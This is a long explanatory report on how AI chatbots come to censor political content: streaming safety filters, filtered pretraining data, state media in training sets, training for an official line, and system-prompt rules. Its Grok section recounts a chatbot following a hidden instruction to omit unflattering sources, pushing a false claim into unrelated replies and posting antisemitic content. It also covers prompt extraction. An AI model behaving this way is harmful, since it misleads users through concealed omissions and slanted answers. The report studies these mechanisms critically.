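Alibaba's Qwen team built a filter to avoid this repetition. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of filter models that anyone can download and use. One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads a complete question or answer. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it. Both label text as safe, controversial or unsafe and assign any problem to a category, one of which is "Politically Sensitive Topics".

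The streaming version is itself a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer. One classifier judges the user's question, which goes to the filter and the chatbot at the same time. The other judges the answer. After each new token it computes a label from the question and everything written so far:

$$c_t = g(q, y_1, \dots, y_t) \in \{\text{safe}, \text{controversial}, \text{unsafe}\}.$$

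The filter keeps its earlier calculations, so it reads each token only once. *FreoStream* (2026) formally describes the simplest design, in which the software stops the answer at the first token flagged as unsafe. One mistaken flag can then end a harmless answer, so Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row.

Training such a filter requires examples that show where an answer goes wrong, but people rarely agree on the exact token, so Zhao and colleagues automated the search. They cut each bad answer off after each token in turn and had several language models continue it. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the cut-off point became a candidate. A large Qwen model then judged only the text up to that point, without guessing what might follow. They marked the first token that failed both tests as the start of the bad content.

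The second test matters because a fragment can contain nothing banned and still usually continue into banned material, as the opening words of a sentence about a protest might. With the continuations alone, the filter would learn to block the subject itself. The judge is meant to prevent a block until banned material actually appears in the text.

In about 86 percent of 813 test answers, the first flagged token fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Overall, the streaming version's F1 scores were around two points lower than those of the version that reads complete text. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a filter catches most of the harmful text and raises few false alarms.

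Checking an answer as it streams lowers the average score by only two points, but the loss on political content can be larger. Operators can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets it through. On Alibaba's own collection of political answers, the largest streaming model scored 90.9 in strict mode, slightly better than the full-text version's 90.4. In loose mode it scored 70.5, against 85.3 for the full-text version. A partial answer seems to be enough to recognise a sensitive subject, but often not enough to tell a debatable answer from a clearly forbidden one. A company that wants reliable political filtering in real time therefore has a reason to choose strict mode and accept more false alarms.

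*FreoStream* similarly reports that streaming filters in general often block sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable when users try to trick them.

A streaming filter can also help revise an answer instead of blocking it. Zhao and colleagues connected theirs to a system that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens. When the filter flags something, the system rolls the answer back and steers the model towards a safer version, with up to five retries. On a set of harmful prompts, the share of answers that a reviewing model rated safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

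That experiment concerned general safety, and there is no evidence here that any company uses the method for politics. If one did, the filter could produce soft censorship. The user would see a smooth answer instead of an error message, and the discarded draft might never leave the server.

### What does a filter count as political?

Qwen3Guard defines "Politically Sensitive Topics" as only the deliberate creation or spread of "demonstrably untrue" information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when this could deceive the public or cause social harm. An accurate account of the Tiananmen killings is safe under this definition, although it could violate Article 4.

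The test results raise some doubt about whether the filter follows its definition. Alibaba's in-house political test set contains 1,412 prompts, 862 of them labeled harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on this set in strict mode, while seven filters from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Language doesn't explain the gap, since one of the seven, WildGuard, scored 82.0 on a general safety test in Chinese but only 17.8 on the political set.

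The other filters may have no category for political falsehoods, or Alibaba's set may label as harmful some requests that other developers consider ordinary. The scores fit both explanations, so deciding between them would require reading the prompts.

An independent test gives some support to the second. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several filters on 665 prompts from Taiwanese chatbot users and a popular Taiwanese forum, 532 of which local annotators had labelled safe. Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 21 of the safe prompts, and 18 of those were political. One asked the chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it meant for the Taiwan Strait, which is not deliberately spreading falsehoods.

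The sample is small. The false alarm rate was only about a third as high in loose mode, so most of the flags seem to have come from the "controversial" label. Chu and colleagues were also comparing Qwen3Guard with their own filter, trained on similar Taiwanese prompts. Still, an error rate of 4 percent would matter in daily use if nearly all the errors fell on one subject. The Qwen team acknowledges that its filter may not account for regional laws and norms.

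Alibaba sells filters based on Qwen3Guard to businesses that use its hosted models, and their labels look different from the published definition. According to Alibaba Cloud, the labels include political figures, political entities, politically sensitive individuals and prompts for generating political content, as well as Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism. Each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100. None of these labels requires a statement to be false, and the political figures label would fit an answer that merely names Xi Jinping.

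A blocked request returns the error "data_inspection_failed", essentially the same code that Ablove and colleagues found in the traffic of Qwen's chatbot, so the chatbot and the business service may well share a moderation system. But Qwen3Guard appeared months after the March 2025 test, so it may not be the filter that hid the answer about China's leader.

Customers can switch off most of the labels, but not certain "red-line" ones. Qwen Cloud, a platform that offers Qwen models through an API, moderates every request automatically. Its *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* says the platform screens the user's prompt, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the generated text. DeepSeek's API also has an output filter. Its documentation for the current models, *Chat Completions API*, still lists "content_filter" among the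 reasons an answer may end. Testing a model through a company's API is therefore not a test of the weights alone.

Such filters are also common outside China. Microsoft runs classification models on the AI models it hosts, using four levels of severity for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. None of these categories is political. An accurate account of June 1989 could register under violence, but the name of a country's leader would not.

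## How does a content rule get trained into the weights?

A model can learn a content rule from pretraining documents, from the example answers and feedback used in post-training, or from another model's outputs.

### Text that never reaches the model

For decades, Chinese censors have deleted posts about protests, so the Chinese web contains little text about them, as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Ball and Hackemann argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) that a government can influence foreign models through such gaps without the models' developers knowing.

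Chinese developers have also described removing text themselves. *PanGu-α* (2021), a paper on an early Chinese language model, describes deleting any web document that contained more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive words. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper on another early model, describes a list of 9,759 words in two classes. The developers removed the whole article if it contained a "black" word, but only the paragraph if it contained a "blue" one. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes an open training dataset that excludes a text if sensitive characters fill more than half of any line.

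If a long news report uses one listed word once, the PanGu-α rule keeps the report, the ChineseWebText rule almost certainly keeps it, and the Yuan rule deletes all or part of it. It is unclear how many of the listed words were political. The ChineseWebText paper names drugs, violence and racial discrimination as targets, but it also gives national security as a reason for filtering.

Better evidence of political filtering comes from later years. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 press report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate core socialist values. According to Pan and Xu, the regulator reported in 2025 that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages.

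Ablove and colleagues doubt that anyone can exclude everything objectionable from so much text. They may be right, but computing power is not the main obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing material related to biological threats from a pretraining dataset. A keyword check cleared about 92 percent of the documents. A small classifier then checked the rest, using less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. Political material would probably be harder to filter, because a mention of 1989 can appear in a memoir, a film review or an argument on a football forum.

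### What state media adds

Governments also add text to the web, much of it free to read. In *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six linked studies in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the Chinese government's text reaches training data and how it affects the models.

They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset with nearly 190 million Chinese documents. For each pair of documents, they compared the five-word sequences. If sequence $i$ occurs $a_i$ times in one document and $b_i$ times in the other, the similarity is

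$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents of equal length reach that score if they share a fifth of their sequences and neither repeats a sequence.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. A model trained on this dataset therefore gets much more of the government's wording on the subjects the government cares about most.

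Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all those sites would still keep most of the copied text. This may also be why studies that count by website find so little state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media sites supply just 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another public dataset. But the two studies define state media differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

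OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's texts and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of CulturaX in general. A model is unlikely to produce the right ten words by chance, so the completed phrases were probably in the training data.

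To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on other state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All then went through the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China.

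After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections had the same effect, but more weakly. Since the unscripted state news covered similar events, the scripting itself seems to have made a difference. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing overlaps with Chinese.

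The experiment shows that state text can shift a model in this direction, but it probably overstates the size of the effect. The model was trained on the scripted articles in one block at the end of pretraining, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would normally be scattered among a vast number of other documents. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

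If state media has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one written in Chinese and one in English, after both had been put into the same language and left unlabelled. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. With a language model as the judge, the Chinese answer was rated more favourable in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked online. Those models are now old, but the team replicated the main comparison with the newest models available at publication.

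A more innocent explanation is that people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China. The sixth study bears on this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. In the freest countries, answers in the local language were about the same or slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but national pride alone wouldn't obviously produce it. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study settles the matter, and rest their case on all six together.

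State media may have more influence in languages with less text online. Li and colleagues found that it supplies 7.8 percent of web pages in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur, but only 1.0 percent in Russian. The Uyghur figure includes independent broadcasters and outlets from any country, so it is not a measure of Chinese propaganda. The classification lists the American agency behind Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

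Independent outlets are also withdrawing their text by blocking the programs that collect web pages, which they do far more often than government-controlled outlets. In English web data, government-controlled outlets' share of all state and public media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise, from 2024, to this blocking. State and public media together still supply only about 0.2 percent of the English pages.

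### Example answers and feedback

In post-training, a developer can teach a rule directly by showing the model a question with the desired answer. The training program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token $y_t$ of the desired answer to question $q$.

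Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. That is at least ten times the 500 in the national standard. The questions are meant for testing, but companies that have to pass the test have a reason to train on similar ones.

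Teaching an official line takes more work than teaching refusals, because someone has to write the answers. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Minzu University of China in Beijing did it. The team continued pretraining a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on 33.7 gigabytes of official news, government websites, policies and books. The material covered sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity.

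The team then prepared example answers. Foreign ministry press conferences were already in question-and-answer form, and the team used a language model to convert other official texts to the same format. It also paired unwelcome statements with rebuttals. One pair answers the statement that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan with the rebuttal that Pakistan firmly regards Taiwan as part of China. Such pairs teach a model to contradict users as well as to repeat a position.

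The team's scoring scale gives 5 points to an answer fully in line with China's mainstream values, 3 to a neutral answer, and 1 to an answer completely contrary to those values. A refusal gets 0, less than open disagreement. A model trained to do well on this scale would practise soft censorship and almost never refuse.

A developer can also train on feedback, as a research centre funded by the Hong Kong government did with its model, HKGAI-V1. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20,000 officials use the model's applications. The centre started from DeepSeek's model and adjusted all of its weights.

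Local annotators first corrected answers to a set of questions about values, mathematics, coding and science. The team used the corrections to train a second model, HKValue-Aligner, which rewrites an answer as the annotators might have. They then ran it on many more answers to produce pairs of an original and a preferred revision, so a limited amount of human work could shape a much larger training set.

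A reward model then learned to score answers from such preferences. The standard formula gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,y_1)}}{e^{r(q,y_1)} + e^{r(q,y_2)}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of two points corresponds to a preference of about 88 percent. In the final stage, reinforcement learning changed the main model's weights to maximise

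$$\mathbb{E}[r(q,y)] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from the original model's. It helps preserve the model's other abilities while the rewards change its behaviour. HKGAI-V1 scored 90.4 on a general knowledge test, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8.

The political content comes from the annotators and the definition of a good answer, not from these formulas. In one of the centre's tests, a "safe" answer had to be ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong. On sensitive Hong Kong questions, the evaluators rated 79 percent of HKGAI-V1's answers safe, compared with 10.7 percent of ChatGPT's. But on ordinary safety questions ChatGPT did better, with 91 percent to HKGAI-V1's 82. ChatGPT's low score on the Hong Kong questions therefore seems to reflect the political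 content of its answers, judged by the centre's definition of safety, more than a general weakness on safety.

The training also appears to have replaced refusals with answers. On 100 politically and culturally sensitive questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 56 percent and HKGAI-V1 refused 13 percent, or none when it could search. Part of the difference may come from filters, because Han and colleagues also recorded moderation warnings or errors for DeepSeek-V3. They describe the new answers as factual and unbiased, but this is their own judgement, and their project counts compliance with mainland law as part of safety.

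When users tried to trick the models with manipulative instructions, HKGAI-V1 gave unsafe answers 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for ChatGPT and 6 percent for the Chinese chatbot Kimi. Han and colleagues suspect that the alignment training created new weaknesses. They also acknowledge that their annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in Hong Kong.

### Distillation

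Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest form uses the formula given above for example answers, with the teacher's answers as $y$. The student learns to make those answers probable whether they are true, false or evasive. If the teacher's answer about 1989 is only that the army restored order, the student learns to give that answer and omit the rest.

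Gao and colleagues used this method deliberately in the last stage of training. A small Qwen model, fine-tuned on badly behaved responses to make it ask provocative questions, wrote the prompts. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B wrote the approved answers. A third model, from another Chinese developer, removed answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 examples.

The examples had a large effect. The finished model averaged 4.80 out of 5 in Chinese and 4.59 in English. Without the last stage it averaged 3.72 and 2.06, so training on the official text and example answers still left its English score slightly below GPT-4o's 2.10. The judge was itself a Qwen model and may have favoured answers in the style of Qwen models, although it gave the same score as human annotators about 87 percent of the time. The student also outscored its teacher, which averaged 4.40 and 3.60,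 probably because the third model had removed the teacher's weaker answers.

Distillation can also pass on a rule by accident. A developer who wants a Chinese model's reasoning skill might collect its answers to a broad set of questions, including some about history. Training a student model on those answers would teach it the teacher's evasions along with the skill. If the developer collects the answers through a hosted service, some may be refusals from the service's filter, and training on them would build the filter's rule into the student's weights. Using only mathematics questions would make this much less likely. Finding out how much censorship a particular student has inherited requires testing that student.

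### Deliberate training or censored data?

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about people, events and organisations in Chinese politics, drawn from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They repeated each question in 100 separate conversations per model, but in fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

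In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

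The Chinese models refused more in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should refuse far more in Chinese. This is fairly good evidence that the data is not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive, because what a model learns from Chinese text can carry over into other languages, as it did in the Llama experiment.

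The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about the charity law or Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu take this as evidence that the main cause is not weaker technology, different customers or general features of the training data. The argument works well against the first two explanations but is less convincing against censored data, because they confirmed their choice of questions by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on them. A model trained on the censored web with no further intervention would also know more about these topics than about the sensitive ones.

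The timing of the releases is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals. ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused far less than later Chinese models, while the American models' refusal rates barely changed. But ChatGLM is a single early model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain the difference. They caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

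Together, the two studies give stronger evidence of deliberate intervention. The American models in Waight and colleagues' audits had been trained on Chinese state media and favoured the government when they answered in Chinese, yet the GPT models in Pan and Xu's tests almost never refused. Exposure to state media can evidently produce a slant without refusals. The high refusal rates therefore suggest a deliberate choice, by the company or by the maker of a model it copied. Slanted and false answers are harder to trace, since censored data and deliberate training can both produce them.

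Even a deliberate refusal may not come from the weights. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, where a filter may refuse instead of the model. A comparison with another study hints that many of the refusals came from the models. In Pan and Xu's supplement, questions about Chinese leaders drew few refusals, whereas Ablove and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Qwen websites blocked a plain question about who leads China. So the APIs probably did not use the same filters as those websites, but they may have used others. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. The refusal would look the same whether a filter reacted to a word in the answer or the model applied a trained-in rule too broadly.

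## What can a system prompt enforce?

A company can also write a content rule into the system prompt, the text placed before every question, without retraining the model or adding a filter. The best documented examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which changed the instructions to its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. Evidence that any company enforces a government's rules this way is much weaker.

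### How an instruction changes an answer

A system prompt changes the model's input without changing its weights. The prompt's effect on an answer depends on how strongly training already favours one reply over another.

The model gives every possible next token a score. If two tokens $A$ and $B$ have scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{z_A - z_B}.$$

Suppose $A$ begins a frank answer, $B$ begins an evasive one, and no other token is likely. If $A$ leads by 2 points, the model picks it 88 percent of the time. An instruction that moves the gap 4 points towards $B$ cuts this to 12 percent. But if training had given $A$ a lead of 8 points, the model would still pick $A$ 98 percent of the time after the same instruction. Real instructions don't move every gap equally, but this is roughly why a prompt can reverse a weak tendency and hardly affect a strong one.

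The model must also learn to treat the system prompt as instructions. A pretrained model might continue a list of rules by writing more rules. In post-training, developers show it examples of an assistant following instructions placed in the system prompt. Developers can't assume that a model has this ability. According to the release notes for *DeepSeek-R1*, the official app used no system prompt, and the model card for the May 2025 update, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists support for system prompts as a new feature.

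Once a model can follow a system prompt, a one-sentence rule adds only about 20 tokens to each conversation. The rule takes effect in the next conversation, and the operator can delete it just as fast. The operator's software can also insert different text depending on the user's country or employer, so the same model can serve many audiences. Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, reports that the state of Maharashtra has approved its Indus workspace for about 2,500 officials. A company with such a customer could write separate instructions for it without changing the model.

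### Three changes to Grok

No government ordered the changes to Grok. They are useful here because they show how this layer behaves, whoever wants the rule.

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The effect was soft censorship, because a user who asked about misinformation could get a fluent answer that left out Musk and Trump.

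Users found the instruction when they asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, with a setting on that displays the model's reasoning. The reasoning referred to explicit instructions not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes reproducing this once. The instruction's exact wording came from screenshots posted by the user Wyatt Walls, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

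By that Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). xAI already let users see Grok's prompt, which helped them confirm the problem, but it did not yet publish a record of changes.

The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. For a few hours that day, the Grok account on X kept bringing up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

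xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Its statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, describes the change only as directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", without giving the wording. The baseball reply illustrates a weakness of the layer. A system prompt precedes every question, including those it has nothing to do with, and the model has to judge when a rule applies. A badly written rule can therefore spread into every conversation and expose itself.

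xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring, as Gonzales reported for eWeek. Few companies publish their prompts. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that, of the major companies it checked, xAI and Anthropic were among the only ones that did.

The July episode was the most serious, and its cause is less clear. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler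 and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It suspended the Grok account's replies that evening.

xAI later blamed a different text. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update had also made Grok draw directly on users' existing posts, even when these contained extremist views, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports.

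The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, because the published line had been in place since the weekend but the worst posts followed the update. However, both texts were probably in use on 8 July, so outsiders can't separate their effects. Under xAI's explanation, a mild-sounding instruction could have such an extreme result because the model read it together with users' posts and imitated hostile threads.

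xAI published the new prompt on GitHub. However, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the blamed line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had already published. He thought the company's manual process for updating the public copy was inadequate. Two months after xAI promised openness, then, the public record had missed the very instruction the company held responsible.

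### Could xAI fix Grok by prompt?

Musk gave two explanations for Grok's behaviour in July, each involving a different layer of control. On a livestream he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and on X he blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that a change had brought back an old fault. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes both remarks. If the regression was the whole problem, a better prompt might have solved it. But even this explanation involves training, because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's message as one stretch of text and learns mostly in post-training which to follow when they conflict.

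On 13 July, Musk complained in a post that the internet contains a vast amount of left-wing text, much less right-wing text and little in between (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). His complaint, accurate or not, concerns pretraining. Developers can use a system prompt to request different answers, but it can't change what the model learned from those documents. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and that they learned to predict text from unfiltered online data.

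Grok's record before July is consistent with this. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk's opinions, including on immigration and transgender issues. xAI had also tried to shape Grok's politics in post-training. It instructed its human "AI tutors" to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News. None of this shows how far a forceful prompt could have changed Grok's answers, since nobody outside xAI knows which instructions the company tried and dropped.

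A smaller problem later in July shows how xAI divided the work between the prompt and the model. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for its maker's views. xAI first added a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) found in the public record on 15 July. It required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was a quick fix for behaviour that came from the model's weights. xAI also said it intended to correct the behaviour in the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

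### Do any prompts carry a state's rules?

DeepSeek's own documents are the firmest evidence for a Chinese service, and they suggest that it didn't use the system prompt for censorship in the first half of 2025. The app went from no system prompt to the two-line one described earlier, which contains no content rule. The separate template for web searches is much longer, but it deals with citations, length and layout. One line in it reads like ordinary style advice but could have a political side effect. When a question asks for a list, the line discourages the model from mentioning what the search results did not provide, which would make it harder to notice if someone had removed pages from the results.

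A very different text circulates online as the *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt*. It includes instructions to "comply with Chinese laws and regulations" and to maintain political neutrality "according to company guidelines". If genuine, it would be a clear example of a state's rules in a prompt, but the page where it appears gives no origin for it, and the text contradicts DeepSeek's documentation. It is also inconsistent, giving the model's knowledge cutoff first as December 2023 and later as the current date. Chatbots sometimes invent a plausible system prompt when a user asks for one, and that may have happened here.

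Prompts attributed to two other Chinese services are somewhat more believable but less informative. *豆包、kimi 这些大模型系统提示词里写了啥?* (云中江树, 2024), a WeChat post, reproduces one for Doubao, dated August 2024. The prompt covers the length, format and style of answers and has no political rule. A Kimi prompt from the same writer, copied on East China Normal University's developer site, sets the goal of helping users while keeping content "safe and compliant" (安全合规). In China, compliance would include the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. This phrase is probably the closest thing to a state rule in a Chinese prompt, but it is vague, and the text didn't come from Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer.

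Better examples may be lacking because a company that has already met the national standard through training and filters gains little from repeating the rules in a prompt. Companies could still use prompts for temporary orders, such as how to describe a dismissed minister, and outsiders might never see those prompts.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case outside China of a state seeking its own version of a chatbot, but that version doesn't rely on a prompt. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a ChatGPT for government use, adapted through post-training. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The global ChatGPT would remain available there, with notices when local law restricted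 an answer.

On the same day, OpenAI published its policy on national versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It allows a local version to change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and requires each answer to disclose what the law has removed and why. A chatbot that followed a monarchy's official position without saying so would break both promises. However, the promises apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version built for a government. The policy also doesn't specify whether the legal restrictions would be applied through a prompt, a filter or training.

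The American procurement order described above lets vendors offer their system prompts as evidence of neutrality, but it doesn't dictate what the prompts say.

### Where the prompt is stronger and weaker

A system prompt gives a company much finer control than a filter that can only block. The company can use it to require an official name for a disputed territory, steer the model away from certain sources, or have the model state a government's position in the first sentence. Training can do all this too, but retraining and testing a model take far longer than editing a line of a prompt. The prompt is the obvious choice for a rule that must apply by tomorrow or in only one country.

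A system prompt is a poor choice for a rule that must never fail, because it only makes forbidden answers less likely, whereas a keyword filter blocks the same question every time. If a model followed an instruction 99 percent of the time, a service that received 100,000 questions a day on the subject would still give about 1,000 forbidden answers a day.

A prompt is also hard to keep secret, because the model can repeat it. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to hide the internal name "Sydney", but users extracted the whole prompt, including that instruction. OWASP, a software security organisation, warns in *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)* that developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even without the exact wording, an attacker can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by sending messages and studying the replies.

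Length also limits what a system prompt can enforce. Listing the 10,000 keywords that China's standard requires would add 20,000 to 30,000 tokens to every conversation, at two or three tokens per keyword, and anyone who extracted the prompt would have the whole list. A short phrase like the one in Kimi's reported prompt avoids both problems, but the model must then have learned in training what counts as compliant.

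## What remains when the same model runs outside the company's app?

When a company publishes the weights of the model behind its app, outsiders can ask the model and the app the same questions and estimate how much of the censorship comes from the app.

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions. The app withholds 60 answers, while the downloaded weights, run without a system prompt, search or filter, withhold 35. The service accounts for the difference of 25, and the other 35 answers would be withheld wherever the model runs.

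The 25 points understate the service's effect. The model alone would have answered only 65 questions, so the app withheld 25 of 65 answers, or 38 percent. Its filter might also block answers to the 35 questions that the model already doesn't answer, but nobody can see whether it would. If it would block them all, the company could undo the training without app users noticing, although anyone who downloaded the model would notice at once.

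The totals can also obscure cases where the app answers a question that the bare weights do not. There might be five such questions, perhaps because a web search supplied the facts. For the app to reach a total of 60, the service must then have withheld 30 answers that running the weights alone would have produced. A question-by-question comparison is therefore useful alongside the totals.

### Keeping everything else equal

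The inference works only if the service is the sole difference between the two tests, and other differences slip in easily.

The most obvious problem in comparing an app with a downloaded model is that the two may use different versions. Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for clients, judged 89.8 percent of the answers from one general-purpose Qwen model censored or aligned with the Communist Party, as Luria reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026). On the same 500-question benchmark, Hirundo's figure for Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder, was 46.6 percent, according to the news report *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). If an app ran the first model and a tester downloaded the second, the comparison would show a gap of 43 points even if the app had no filter.

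The system prompt must match too, even if it contains no content rule. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions. In some runs, the system prompt stated that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the stated country was mainland China than when it was the United States, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

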